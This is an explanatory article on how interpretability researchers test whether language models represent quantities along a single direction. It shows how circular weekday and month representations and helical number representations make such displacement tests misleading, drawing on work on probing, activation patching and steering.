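# When a single-direction displacement test misreads nonlinear representations in neural networks

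## What a single-direction displacement test measures

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. A language model keeps one such list for every position in the text, where a position is a word or a piece of a word. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, call the list at one layer and one position an *activation*. Llama 2 7B Chat, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Researchers also treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, so most of their vocabulary is geometric. They describe activations as lying near each other or far apart, moving in directions, and forming lines and curves.

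Suppose a researcher thinks a network tracks some quantity, such as the year a book was published. A single-direction displacement test checks this by feeding in pairs of inputs that differ only in the year and subtracting one activation from the other. The difference is called a *displacement*. If the displacements all point the same way, and a gap of forty years gives one four times as long as a gap of ten, the results support the theory. The test is easy to run and works for many quantities. But it assumes that the values lie along a straight line in activation space, with distance proportional to the difference in value, and a network can track a quantity accurately with a different layout.

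### The prediction and its vector

Written out, the prediction is

a(z₂) − a(z₁) = (z₂ − z₁) · v

where a(z) is the activation when the quantity has the value z, and v is one fixed vector, a list of numbers as long as the activation. Going from 1950 to 1960 should add 10v, going from 1950 to 1990 should add 40v, and going back again should take 40v away.

A single activation carries the prompt's wording, topic and much else besides the value being studied. Researchers therefore often average the activations for all inputs that share a value and use the result, called the *centroid*. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) pools questions with the same answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the centroid for Wednesday. Averaging reduces noise but can hide differences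 in how individual prompts behave.

Theories rarely specify v, so researchers have to estimate it from data. For a property that is either present or absent, they usually take a difference of means, which is the average activation over inputs with the property minus the average over inputs without it. Many researchers build the two sets from *contrastive pairs*, inputs that match except in one respect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used questions such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. The mean of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the two means, so the pairing doesn't affect v and matters only for checking whether individual pairs agree with v. In Braun's experiments, about 150 pairs were enough for most data sets to give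 a vector pointing in almost exactly the same direction as one from 500 pairs. For a quantity with many values, such as a year, researchers can use regression. They fit a(z) = b + z · v to all the activations by least squares, and the slope is v.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of the numbers. Its weights are easy to mistake for v because they also form a list of 4,096 numbers. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that weights and displacements are different kinds of object. If we express one coordinate in units ten times smaller, its entry in every displacement grows tenfold, while the probe's weight on it has to shrink tenfold to give the same reading. The weights describe how to read the quantity from the activation, and they need not point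 in the direction the activation moves when the quantity changes.

*Principal components* are the directions in which a cloud of activations spreads out most, in descending order of spread. People use them to plot activation space or to compress it. Wurgaft and colleagues, for example, cut their activations down to 64 dimensions before fitting anything. The direction of greatest spread may reflect sentence length or punctuation and be unrelated to the quantity under test.

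### Angle, length, residual, output

The test compares the measured displacement d with the predicted displacement p = (z₂ − z₁) · v. The most common comparison is the cosine of the angle between them, d·p / (|d||p|), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The cosine does not depend on length, so careful researchers also report the ratio |d|/|p|. The *residual*, r = d − p, is what remains after subtracting the prediction.

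The residual mixes angle and length together:

|r|² = |d|² + |p|² − 2|d||p| cos θ

Different failures can leave residuals of the same relative size. A displacement leaves a residual as long as itself if it has the right direction but half the predicted length, or if it has the right length but points 60 degrees off. Reporting only the residual omits the most useful clue to what went wrong, which is whether the error was in length or direction.

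The cosine between a predicted and a measured displacement can be statistically significant even when the prediction is a poor match. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far beyond chance, and a researcher may fairly report that the displacement aligns with the theory. But even after the best possible rescaling, a prediction at that angle accounts for only 9% of the displacement's squared length.

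These geometric measurements cannot establish that the network uses the quantity. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that probes reveal what information is present in a representation, not what the model uses. Testing for use requires an intervention such as *activation patching*, in which the experimenter replaces an activation with one from another run and observes the output. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives an example with two prompts. The first states that the linguist will see the student, then restates the event in the passive and stops just before "linguist". The second is identical except that it has an actor in place of the linguist. The experimenter runs the actor prompt but swaps in, at one layer and one position, the activation from the linguist prompt. If the model now completes the sentence with "linguist", that activation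 carried the information and the later layers used it. The position at which the swap works moves from the subject noun in early layers to the last word in late ones, so a displacement measured at the wrong position may miss the quantity entirely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different patching metrics and methods could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

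*Steering* is the most natural intervention for the displacement test. The experimenter adds a multiple of v to the activation, continues the computation, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the quantity itself had changed. Braun, for instance, measured how much steering changed the difference between the model's raw score (its *logit*) for the answer that fits a behaviour and its logit for the opposite answer.

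### A pass on a four-point number line

In a toy network whose activations have only two numbers, the activations for a quantity's values 1, 2, 3 and 4 are (4, 6), (7, 10), (10, 14) and (13, 18). Each step adds (3, 4), so v = (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Change in the quantity | Measured displacement | Length | Cosine with v | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
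| 2 to 4 | (6, 8) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | (9, 12) | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Steering also works. Adding v to the activation for 2 gives (10, 14), which is the activation for 3, so from that layer on the network cannot treat the two cases differently. Real data are noisier. If the activation for 3 were (10, 15), the step from 2 to 3 would have a length of 5.8 and a cosine of 0.995, and the step from 3 to 4 would have a length of 4.2 and a cosine of 0.99. Most people would still call this a pass.

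If rewording the prompt adds (10, −1) to all four activations, the displacements don't change, because the added term cancels in the subtraction. This is a large part of why differences are useful.

The toy network passes because all values share one direction, displacement length is proportional to the change in the quantity, and v is the same whatever the starting point and context. Other networks may meet some of these conditions but not others. If values lie on a straight line but crowd together towards one end, like the numbers on a slide rule, they share a direction but break the proportionality. If they lie on a curve, the direction changes from step to step. Values may also form a perfect number line within each prompt format, but with the line pointing in a different direction from one format to the next. Averaging over formats then produces a v that fits none of them well.

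Braun's thesis uses two related terms. *Universality* means that a feature's direction is the same in every context, and *scalability* means that the feature's strength rises with distance along that direction. Universality allows steps of different lengths, so the step from "actor" to "actress" may be shorter than the step from "man" to "woman". The displacement test is stricter because it requires equal changes to produce equal steps.

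Context matters a good deal in practice. For each of 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, Braun measured how closely 250 individual displacements agreed in direction with their mean. Agreement was high in the six sets where steering worked best, but in the six where it worked worst the displacements scattered, and some were perpendicular to the mean. Across all 36 sets, better agreement went with larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. Braun interprets the scatter as a sign that a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents those behaviours. That is plausible, but a data set that mixes several behaviours under one label would produce similar scatter.

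### The linear representation hypothesis

The test assumes a version of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a strong form, that networks learn no other kind of encoding, from a weak form, that some concepts have directions. It offers a counterexample to the strong form in which a small network encodes items by magnitude rather than direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that the weak form is almost impossible to refute and that much of the literature assumes it to justify a method. The survey recommends that every claim of linearity name its model, layer, feature and data set, partly because earlier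 results varied by data set. GloVe, an early system for turning words into vectors, solved 75% of the word analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings of "linear representation". It can mean that displacements between matched pairs, such as "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman", lie along a common direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. Their experiment on the first meaning is close to a displacement test, but it uses the vectors by which LLaMA-2 scores possible output words instead of the activations of its inner layers. For each of 27 concepts, they averaged the displacements of all word pairs but one and checked whether the omitted pair pointed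 along that average more strongly than random word pairs did. It did for 26 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its parts.

This is good evidence for shared directions, and weaker evidence for the formula above. Doing better than random word pairs is a weak test, and Park and colleagues' definition allows each pair's displacement to have any positive length. They also show that the model's behaviour does not determine the cosine. Stretching and shearing the space of word vectors, and applying the matching inverse change to the activations, changes the angles but leaves every output probability the same. They therefore choose a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. As Yao and colleagues note, a constant offset stays constant under any such change of coordinates. An exact pass on the displacement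 test therefore holds in all of these coordinates, but a cosine of 0.7 would change with them.

The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Chris Olah, in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that an influential earlier definition had combined two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that a network represents several at once by adding their vectors and represents a stronger feature by a longer vector. Olah thinks the mathematical property is the deeper one, and a feature with several dimensions can have it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Their circles for days and months are linear in that each lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions, but non-linear in that no single line contains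 it. A single-direction displacement test checks for a single line, so a network can fail it and still be linear in the wider sense. This is one reason why "the representation is non-linear" is a poor summary of a failed test.

### A predicted shift that holds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide a case in which the straight-line assumption earns its keep. They start from the hypothesis that a concept has a direction d, and derive what should happen to the output when one adds m · d to an activation. The relevant quantity is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the concept divided by the probability of its absence. If a linear read-out of the activation gives the log-odds, then steering should change them by a fixed amount per unit of m:

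log-odds after steering = log-odds before + a · m

Here a is a constant, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve as m increases. In a hypothetical example where the log-odds start at −4 and a is 2, the probability is about 2%, 12%, 50% and 88% when m is 0, 1, 2 and 3.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with five data sets of yes-or-no questions, each built around a persona the model does not normally adopt, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The steering vector was a difference of means. They also varied the number of example answers in the prompt, N, up to 128, because their theory treats examples as evidence that adds to the log-odds independently of steering. The full formula is a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α), where b is the starting level and γ and α describe how fast the evidence accumulates. They fitted the formula to some steering strengths and checked it on others, where its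 predictions matched the model's probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98.

So equal pushes had equal effects at many different starting points. The starting points differed because a prompt with 64 examples puts the model in a quite different state from a prompt with none. The result concerns outputs averaged over many questions, so it doesn't show how uniform the displacements inside the model are. It also holds only for m between −3 and 3 on the three darker personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilistic ones. With larger pushes the relation breaks down, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the straight direction may be valid only in part of the space.

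### What a failure refutes

Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues list three possible reasons, which the experiment cannot distinguish between. The model may represent the concept along something other than a straight line. Their method of constructing the vector may have missed the right direction. Or the model may not represent the concept at all, so no vector would have worked.

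A single-direction displacement test checks a theory about what a network computes together with an assumption about geometry. The theory implies that some quantity changes from z₁ to z₂. To predict that the activation moves by (z₂ − z₁) · v, we must also assume that the quantity's values lie evenly along one line. If the activation does not move that way, then at least one of the two is false (unless v was badly estimated or the layer was wrong), but the test does not show which. Philosophers of science have long made this point about failed predictions in general. A partial match, with a cosine of 0.5 or a displacement of half the expected length, is no easier to interpret.

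When a single-direction displacement test fails, the theory may have picked the wrong quantity, or the network may represent the right quantity nonlinearly. An experiment by Nanda and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues recount, shows why a prior preference for one explanation shouldn't decide the matter. The network had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time, and one could have concluded that the network stored the board nonlinearly. But linear probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network did represent the board linearly, and the first probes had targeted the wrong quantity. Changing a stone from black to white would push the activation one way when Black is to move and the opposite way when White is, so the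 average displacement over a whole game would be close to zero. With the days of the week, the theory has the right quantity but is wrong to assume that the network represents it along a straight line.

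## Values on a circle: the right shift changes direction at every step

A network that tracks the day of the week has to fail a single-direction displacement test on at least one step. If moving forward one day always added the same vector v, moving forward seven days would add 7v. But seven days after Monday is Monday again, so v would have to be zero, and every day would have the same representation. The network could place the days on a line from Monday to Sunday, and then only the step from Sunday back to Monday would differ, with a shift of −6v. The language models that researchers have examined instead place the days in order around a circle, so the shift from one day to the next changes direction at every step.

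### Chords of a circle

Take n equally spaced values on a circle of radius R with its centre at c. Within the plane of the circle, the activation for value k is

a(k) = c + R · (cos(2πk/n), sin(2πk/n))

Subtracting one such activation from another gives the displacement for m steps:

a(k + m) − a(k) = 2R sin(πm/n) · (−sin φ, cos φ), where φ = π(2k + m)/n

The vector in the last bracket has length 1, so the displacement has length 2R sin(πm/n) wherever it starts. Each time k goes up by one, φ grows by 2π/n and the displacement turns through that angle.

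When seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, every step from one day to the next has the same length, but each step is turned 51.4 degrees from the one before. The cosine between the Monday-to-Tuesday step and the Tuesday-to-Wednesday step is therefore 0.62. Between Monday's step and Wednesday's it is −0.22, and between Monday's and Thursday's it is −0.90, so the correct "one day later" displacement for Thursday points almost opposite to the one for Monday.

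The lengths also differ from those on a straight line, though less sharply at first than the directions do. A one-day gap gives a displacement of 0.87R, a two-day gap 1.56R and a three-day gap 1.95R. On a straight line, the second and third would be 1.74R and 2.60R. A four-day gap also gives 1.95R, because four days forward is the same day of the week as three days back. The displacement then shrinks as the gap grows, reaching zero at seven days.

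### Part of the week can pass for a line

Suppose a researcher averages the four one-day displacements between Monday and Friday and uses the result as v. The four fan out on either side of the average, and their cosines with it are 0.22, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.22, a mean of 0.56. If the data cover only Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, there are two displacements and both have a cosine of 0.90 with their average. For N consecutive one-step displacements the general formula is

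mean cosine = sin(πN/n) / (N · sin(π/n))

When N equals n, the numerator is sin π, which is zero. The seven displacements of a full week are the sides of a closed heptagon, so they sum to zero, and their mean cosine with any fixed direction is 0. The difference between the mean activation before each step and the mean activation after it is also zero, because every day appears once in each set and both means equal c.

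So the test result depends on which days are in the data. Questions about office hours, which cover only Monday to Friday, would give a mean cosine of 0.56, with the average vector accounting for 32% of the displacements' squared length. Adding the weekend lowers the mean cosine to 0, even though the circle is perfectly regular in both cases and the network represents the day equally well. With twelve months, the direction changes less at each step. The mean cosine is 0.91 for January to April and 0.64 for January to July, so a data set covering only the spring could easily persuade someone that months lie on a line.

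Regression is more misleading, because it returns a direction even for the whole week. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and fit a line by least squares, the fitted v points exactly from Monday towards Sunday and explains 33% of the spread in the activations. If we start the week on Sunday instead, v turns by 51.4 degrees and still explains 33%. The direction comes from our numbering, and the real step from the last day back to the first points exactly the opposite way.

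### Monday's step on the other days

Researchers often check a vector by measuring it in one place and adding it somewhere else. Let v be the displacement from Monday to Tuesday. We add v to each day's activation and read the result as the day closest to it in angle, measured from the centre of the circle.

| Starting day | Cosine of v with the correct step | Change in angle | Distance from centre | Result reads as |
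|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.62 | +51° | 0.25R | Monday (one day on) |
| Monday | 1 | +51° | 1.00R | Tuesday (one day on) |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | +30° | 1.58R | Wednesday (one day on) |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | +6° | 1.86R | Wednesday (no change) |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −18° | 1.76R | Thursday (no change) |
| Friday | −0.90 | −41° | 1.32R | Thursday (one day back) |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −59° | 0.63R | Friday (one day back) |

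The vector gives the right answer for three of the seven days, and Tuesday barely succeeds, landing 4 degrees past the boundary with Wednesday. Averaged over the week, v moves the angle forward by about 3 degrees instead of 51. An experimenter who reported only that average would conclude that the vector does almost nothing, while one who tested only Sunday, Monday and Tuesday would report complete success.

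Results like these look like the mark of a weak theory, one that has caught something loosely related to the day. Yet the theory is exactly right here, and only the assumption that "a day later" is something one can add has failed. The correct rule is

a(k + 1) = c + Q · (a(k) − c)

where Q turns the plane by 51.4 degrees. The same Q works for all seven days and leaves no residual.

Rotation is the natural operation for quantities that wrap around. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) considers small networks trained on *modular addition*, which starts again from zero at some number n, as clocks do at 12. If a network represents each number by an angle on the unit circle, it can add two numbers by adding their angles. Adding angles u and v gives the point (cos u cos v − sin u sin v, cos u sin v + sin u cos v). Each term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate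 of the other. A fixed shift involves no such products, so it moves every point the same distance in the same direction.

The idea also appears outside language models, in work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. *RotatE* (2019) modelled each relation as a rotation, whereas the earlier TransE had used a shift. Rotation helps with symmetric relations such as "is married to". A half-turn can take each spouse to the other, but a shift that did so would have to equal its own reverse, so it could only be zero.

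### Finding circles without looking for days

Engels and colleagues began by defining when a feature needs more than one dimension, because a circle on a plot can result from the researcher's choice of axes, and two unrelated features plotted together also fill a plane. They call a feature *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, its coordinates split into two groups that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and a code that gives every dog breed its own axis is an example of the second. A feature that no rotation can split in either way is *irreducible*. A circle is irreducible because, however we turn the axes, a point at the far end of one must be at the middle of the other.

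Real data never meet the definition exactly, so the paper replaces it with two scores. The first is the least information that either coordinate gives about the other, across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. When they trained one on an artificial circle, its dictionary vectors spread out around the circumference, each similar to its neighbours. So for real models, they grouped dictionary vectors by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shape.

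In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, they sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 of the groups by eye. In three groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of the 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months at layer 8, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

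The autoencoders had no calendar labels, so these circles are better evidence than a circle fitted to weekday prompts. But people picked the circles out from many shapes that were harder to interpret, and they found no other clear case in about 2,000 Mistral groups. Engels and colleagues do not know whether irreducible features are rare or their method misses most of them.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components of a group. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present. This strength showed up as the radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. This fits Olah's view of linear features in his note for Anthropic, where he adds that a change of meaning should be a change of angle. The radius complicates the displacement test, because two prompts that differ in how prominently they mention the day will have a displacement along the radius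 that is unrelated to which day it is.

### Do the models use the circle?

Engels and colleagues next asked the models questions such as what day is two days from Monday, covering all 49 combinations of a day and a gap of one to seven days, and the 144 equivalent combinations for months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so having a circle evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

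Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 were one day too early, and of its 19 wrong months, 17 were one month too early. We would expect such errors from a representation that places neighbouring values close together, but plain miscounting would produce them too. Llama's weekday errors followed a different pattern, as 18 of the 20 were either Tuesday or Thursday.

To find out whether the circle affects the answer, they patched it. First they reduced the activations at the weekday's position to their five leading principal components. Then they fitted a *circular probe*, a linear map from those five numbers to two, trained by least squares so that day k comes out as near as possible to

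circle(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The patch replaces the whole activation with

ā + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(k′) − P W ā)

Here ā is the average activation over all the prompts, W extracts the five components, P is the probe, P⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which maps a point on the circle back into the five components, and k′ is the day the experimenter wants to put in. (The paper prints the last term as ā alone, but the subtraction only makes sense with P W in front of it.) The patch combines a computed point on the circle with average values for everything else, and uses nothing from a run on a prompt about the new day. Averaging the rest matters because other parts of the activation may still encode the old day, and later layers could use them as a backup.

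They ran 294 such patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months, in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and measured the logit for the original answer minus the logit for the answer the new day should produce. In the early layers, patching the circle, a two-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional activation, worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation at that layer with one from a run on the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last position in the prompt and patches at the weekday's own position come too late.

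Patching the circle usually beat patching all five principal components, even though the circle lies inside them. This is probably because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any traces of the old day, while the circle patch erased it. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the five components contain useful information beyond the circle. The comparison with the full layer is more reliable.

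The probe's success may also partly reflect its being tailored to these particular prompts. Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment in Mistral using the plane that the autoencoder had found in ordinary text. At layer 8, this plane did slightly worse than the tailored probe, with an average logit difference of −2.01 against −2.58, where more negative means a stronger push towards the new answer. At layer 6, the tailored probe had no effect (0.03), while the autoencoder's plane still scored −2.32. The plane from ordinary text seems to be the more stable description of where Mistral represents the day.

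### Reading the angle

These patches used only the seven points where days normally sit. In a further experiment on layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues replaced circle(k′) with points at 21 distances from the centre, from 0 to twice the normal radius, and at 100 angles. For gaps of two, three, four and five days, they recorded which day the model ranked highest as the answer.

Points at the same angle around the centre tended to give the same day, whether they were close in or far out. With a single-direction code, the answer would have changed as the point crossed a series of parallel lines. No ordinary prompt produces most of these positions, so the sweep shows how the later layers respond to the plane, but not where natural activations fall.

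This result is why the transfer table above reads values by angle. It also explains how adding a large vector can leave the answer unchanged. Monday's step pushes the activation for Wednesday almost straight outwards, nearly doubling its distance from the centre but leaving its angle within 6 degrees of where it was. An experimenter would see a large change in the activation and no change in the answer, and might see the same with a randomly chosen vector.

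### Measured circles are less regular

The figures so far assume seven evenly spaced points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B and found neighbouring days 44 to 60 degrees apart, against the ideal 51.4. In a separate set of natural text, the average distance between neighbours was 0.90 of the radius, against the ideal 0.87. The calculations therefore carry over well, with the odd step somewhat longer or shorter than its neighbours. (What lies between the days is more doubtful: Engels and colleagues saw "very late on Monday" move towards Tuesday, and Gupta and colleagues question whether the model uses such positions.)

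Gupta and colleagues also tested how context affects the circle. They took web excerpts of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) that ended in a weekday, and found that the activations for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. They then replaced the final word with each of the other six days, which gave seven versions of every excerpt. Subtracting the average activation of the seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23. Different contexts had shifted the whole circle and somewhat resized it, but had hardly rotated it.

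The shared shift cancels in each displacement, as on the toy number line. Because the circle keeps its orientation, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in roughly the same direction across excerpts. So on a circle, the displacements for one pair of days can agree closely across hundreds of contexts, but a researcher can still be wrong to expect the same vector for the next pair.

A more serious departure is that the shape often isn't flat. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circles by the way people write. How often two months turn up near each other in text depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February are about as closely linked as November and December. They prove that simple models which learn one vector per word from such counts will place the months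 at

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, …)

where θ is the month's angle in the year. The first two coordinates are the familiar circle. The next two form a second circle, which the months go round twice a year, and so on with smaller and smaller circles. The predicted shapes matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model. The circle even survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words vary with the season and carry the same information.

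The extra circles matter more for displacements than for plots. Suppose the first circle has radius a₁ and the second has half that, which is about the smallest their formula allows when the link between months weakens exponentially with the interval. On a plot of the months, the second circle looks like a minor wobble. But a one-month step is a twelfth of a turn on the first circle and a sixth of a turn on the second, so it covers 0.52 a₁ on the first and 0.50 a₁ on the second. Nearly half of the squared displacement therefore lies outside the plane of the first circle, and the cosine between consecutive one-month steps drops from 0.87 to 0.69.

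A researcher who accounted only for the main circle would find a large residual and might take it as evidence against the theory. Olah had warned of something like this in a note for Anthropic, suggesting that what looks like noise beyond the first few components may be essential to the geometry.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured both circles in word vectors built from 17 million words of Wikipedia. A month's step was typically 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second, compared with the 30 and 60 that the theory predicts. The first three dimensions make a saddle-shaped loop that researchers call a "Pringle". The twelve steps add up to zero however many circles there are, because the last one returns to January.

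### A circle in the input, ordinary addition in the middle

If a model stores Monday as an angle, it might find "two days after Monday" by turning the angle further. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this at layer 25 of Mistral. They fitted a regression to the activations at the last position and subtracted everything that the starting day and the size of the gap could explain separately. The remainder formed a very clear circle, ordered by the answer. They suggested that the model might compute the answer with trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular addition do.

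Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested that idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found it wrong for that model. They recovered the weekday circle at the position of the input day, across layers. At the last position, the model had combined the day and the gap by layer 18, but a circle for the answer did not reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 they found ordinary addition. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February.

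Their best evidence comes from patching between tasks. When they patched the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a plain sum such as "3 + 5 =", the model usually printed the month question's uncorrected total, which was 14 for the August example. (Sometimes it printed 114, perhaps because calendar sums never need the hundreds digit.) This worked in more than 60% of cases and never produced a month. Patching from 6 + 8 into a month question tended to give February.

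Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on plain sums, from 81% to 37% on months and from 92% to 41% on weekdays. The weekday patches make sense only if the model represents Monday as 5, a numbering the researchers admit they cannot explain.

These findings are compatible with the patching results of Engels and colleagues, which showed that the circle carries the input day to the later layers. A rotation relates the activation for Monday to the activation for Tuesday, but the network need not perform that rotation to compute its answer. The result of a test therefore depends on where the researcher measures. "Two months after January" and "twelve months after March" both lead to March, so on a circle of answers they should have the same position, with zero displacement between them. At layer 18, however, the model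 represents 3 for the first question and 15 for the second. A test for a circle of months there would give a poor match because the model represents a different quantity at that layer, not because of the circle's geometry.

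## Values on a helix: the match depends on the size of the step

Numbers never return to their starting point as the days of the week do, but parts of them repeat. The last digit comes round every ten steps, and odd and even alternate. A network that does arithmetic can use both the size of a number and its place in these cycles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in the activations of three language models. They describe the activation for a number a as

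activation(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a matrix that gives each of the nine functions its own direction in activation space. The first function, a itself, advances along a line. The rest go round four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers to complete a turn. (The circle of period 2 is really just two points, because its sine is zero at every whole number.) A line combined with one circle makes a *helix*, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalized helix.

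### One turn every ten numbers

With a single circle, the activation for the value z is

a(z) = zc · u + R · (cos(2πz/T) · e₁ + sin(2πz/T) · e₂)

Here u, e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, c is the distance travelled along the axis u for each unit of z, R is the radius and T is the number of units in a full turn. A step of k units moves the activation kc along the axis. It also moves it across the axis by a chord of the circle, with length 2R |sin(πk/T)|, as for the days of the week. The two movements are perpendicular, so the cosine between the displacement and the axis is

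cos θ = kc / √(k²c² + 4R² sin²(πk/T))

The starting value does not appear in the formula. Only the size of the step matters. With c = 1, R = 5 and T = 10, it gives:

| Step | Movement along axis | Movement across axis | Length | Cosine with axis | Squared length along axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.09 | 3.25 | 0.31 | 9% |
| 2 | 2 | 5.88 | 6.21 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 11.18 | 0.45 | 20% |
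| 9 | 9 | 3.09 | 9.52 | 0.95 | 89% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 18.03 | 0.83 | 69% |

In the same network, the test gives an exact pass for numbers ten apart, such as 23 and 33, but for neighbouring numbers the predicted direction accounts for 9% of the displacement. The lengths also fail to match the prediction, since a step of five produces a longer displacement than a step of ten. The problem fades for very large steps because the movement across the axis can never exceed 2R, and the cosine stays above 0.98 from a step of 50 upwards.

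One-step displacements also differ from each other, in a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The step from 3 to 4 is identical to the step from 13 to 14, but its cosine with the step from 8 to 9 is −0.81. This makes some natural choices of data misleading. *Understanding the Countably Infinite* (2023) compared small networks that had learned to name the next number, and plotted the vectors from 9 to 10, 19 to 20, 29 to 30 and so on. The vectors pointed in nearly the same direction in a network that used place value, but their angles varied widely in one that had learned numbers as a list. The comparison shows which network treated the tens boundaries systematically, but it could not have distinguished a line from a helix, because all these steps start at the same point of a ten-number turn.

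### Averaging hides the circle

If the researcher fixes the step size and averages the displacements over ten consecutive starting values, the movements across the axis cancel, as the seven one-day steps of a full week do. The average is exactly kc · u, the straight-line prediction with v = c · u. It therefore has a cosine of 1 and a residual of zero for every step size, including one and five. Yet each individual displacement for a step of one has a residual of 3.09, about three times the length of the predicted displacement.

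This can happen even when the data don't cover whole turns. The average of all one-step displacements from 0 to N is (a(N) − a(0))/N, because the intermediate terms cancel. This average lies within two degrees of the axis for values from 0 to 99, but its cosine with the axis is only 0.45 for values from 0 to 5.

The fit of a linear regression also depends on how far apart the numbers are. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a straight line explains 97% of the spread in these activations. That figure mostly reflects how well the line separates 5 from 95, while the 9% in the table reflects how well it separates 5 from 6. Over the numbers 0 to 9, a straight line explains 49% of the spread, and the fitted v is 44 degrees off the true axis.

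Averaging over different numbers causes this problem, but averaging over prompts that mention the same number does not, because those prompts share a position on the helix. A researcher can guard against the problem by sorting displacements by step size and reporting the individual cosines along with the cosine of the mean.

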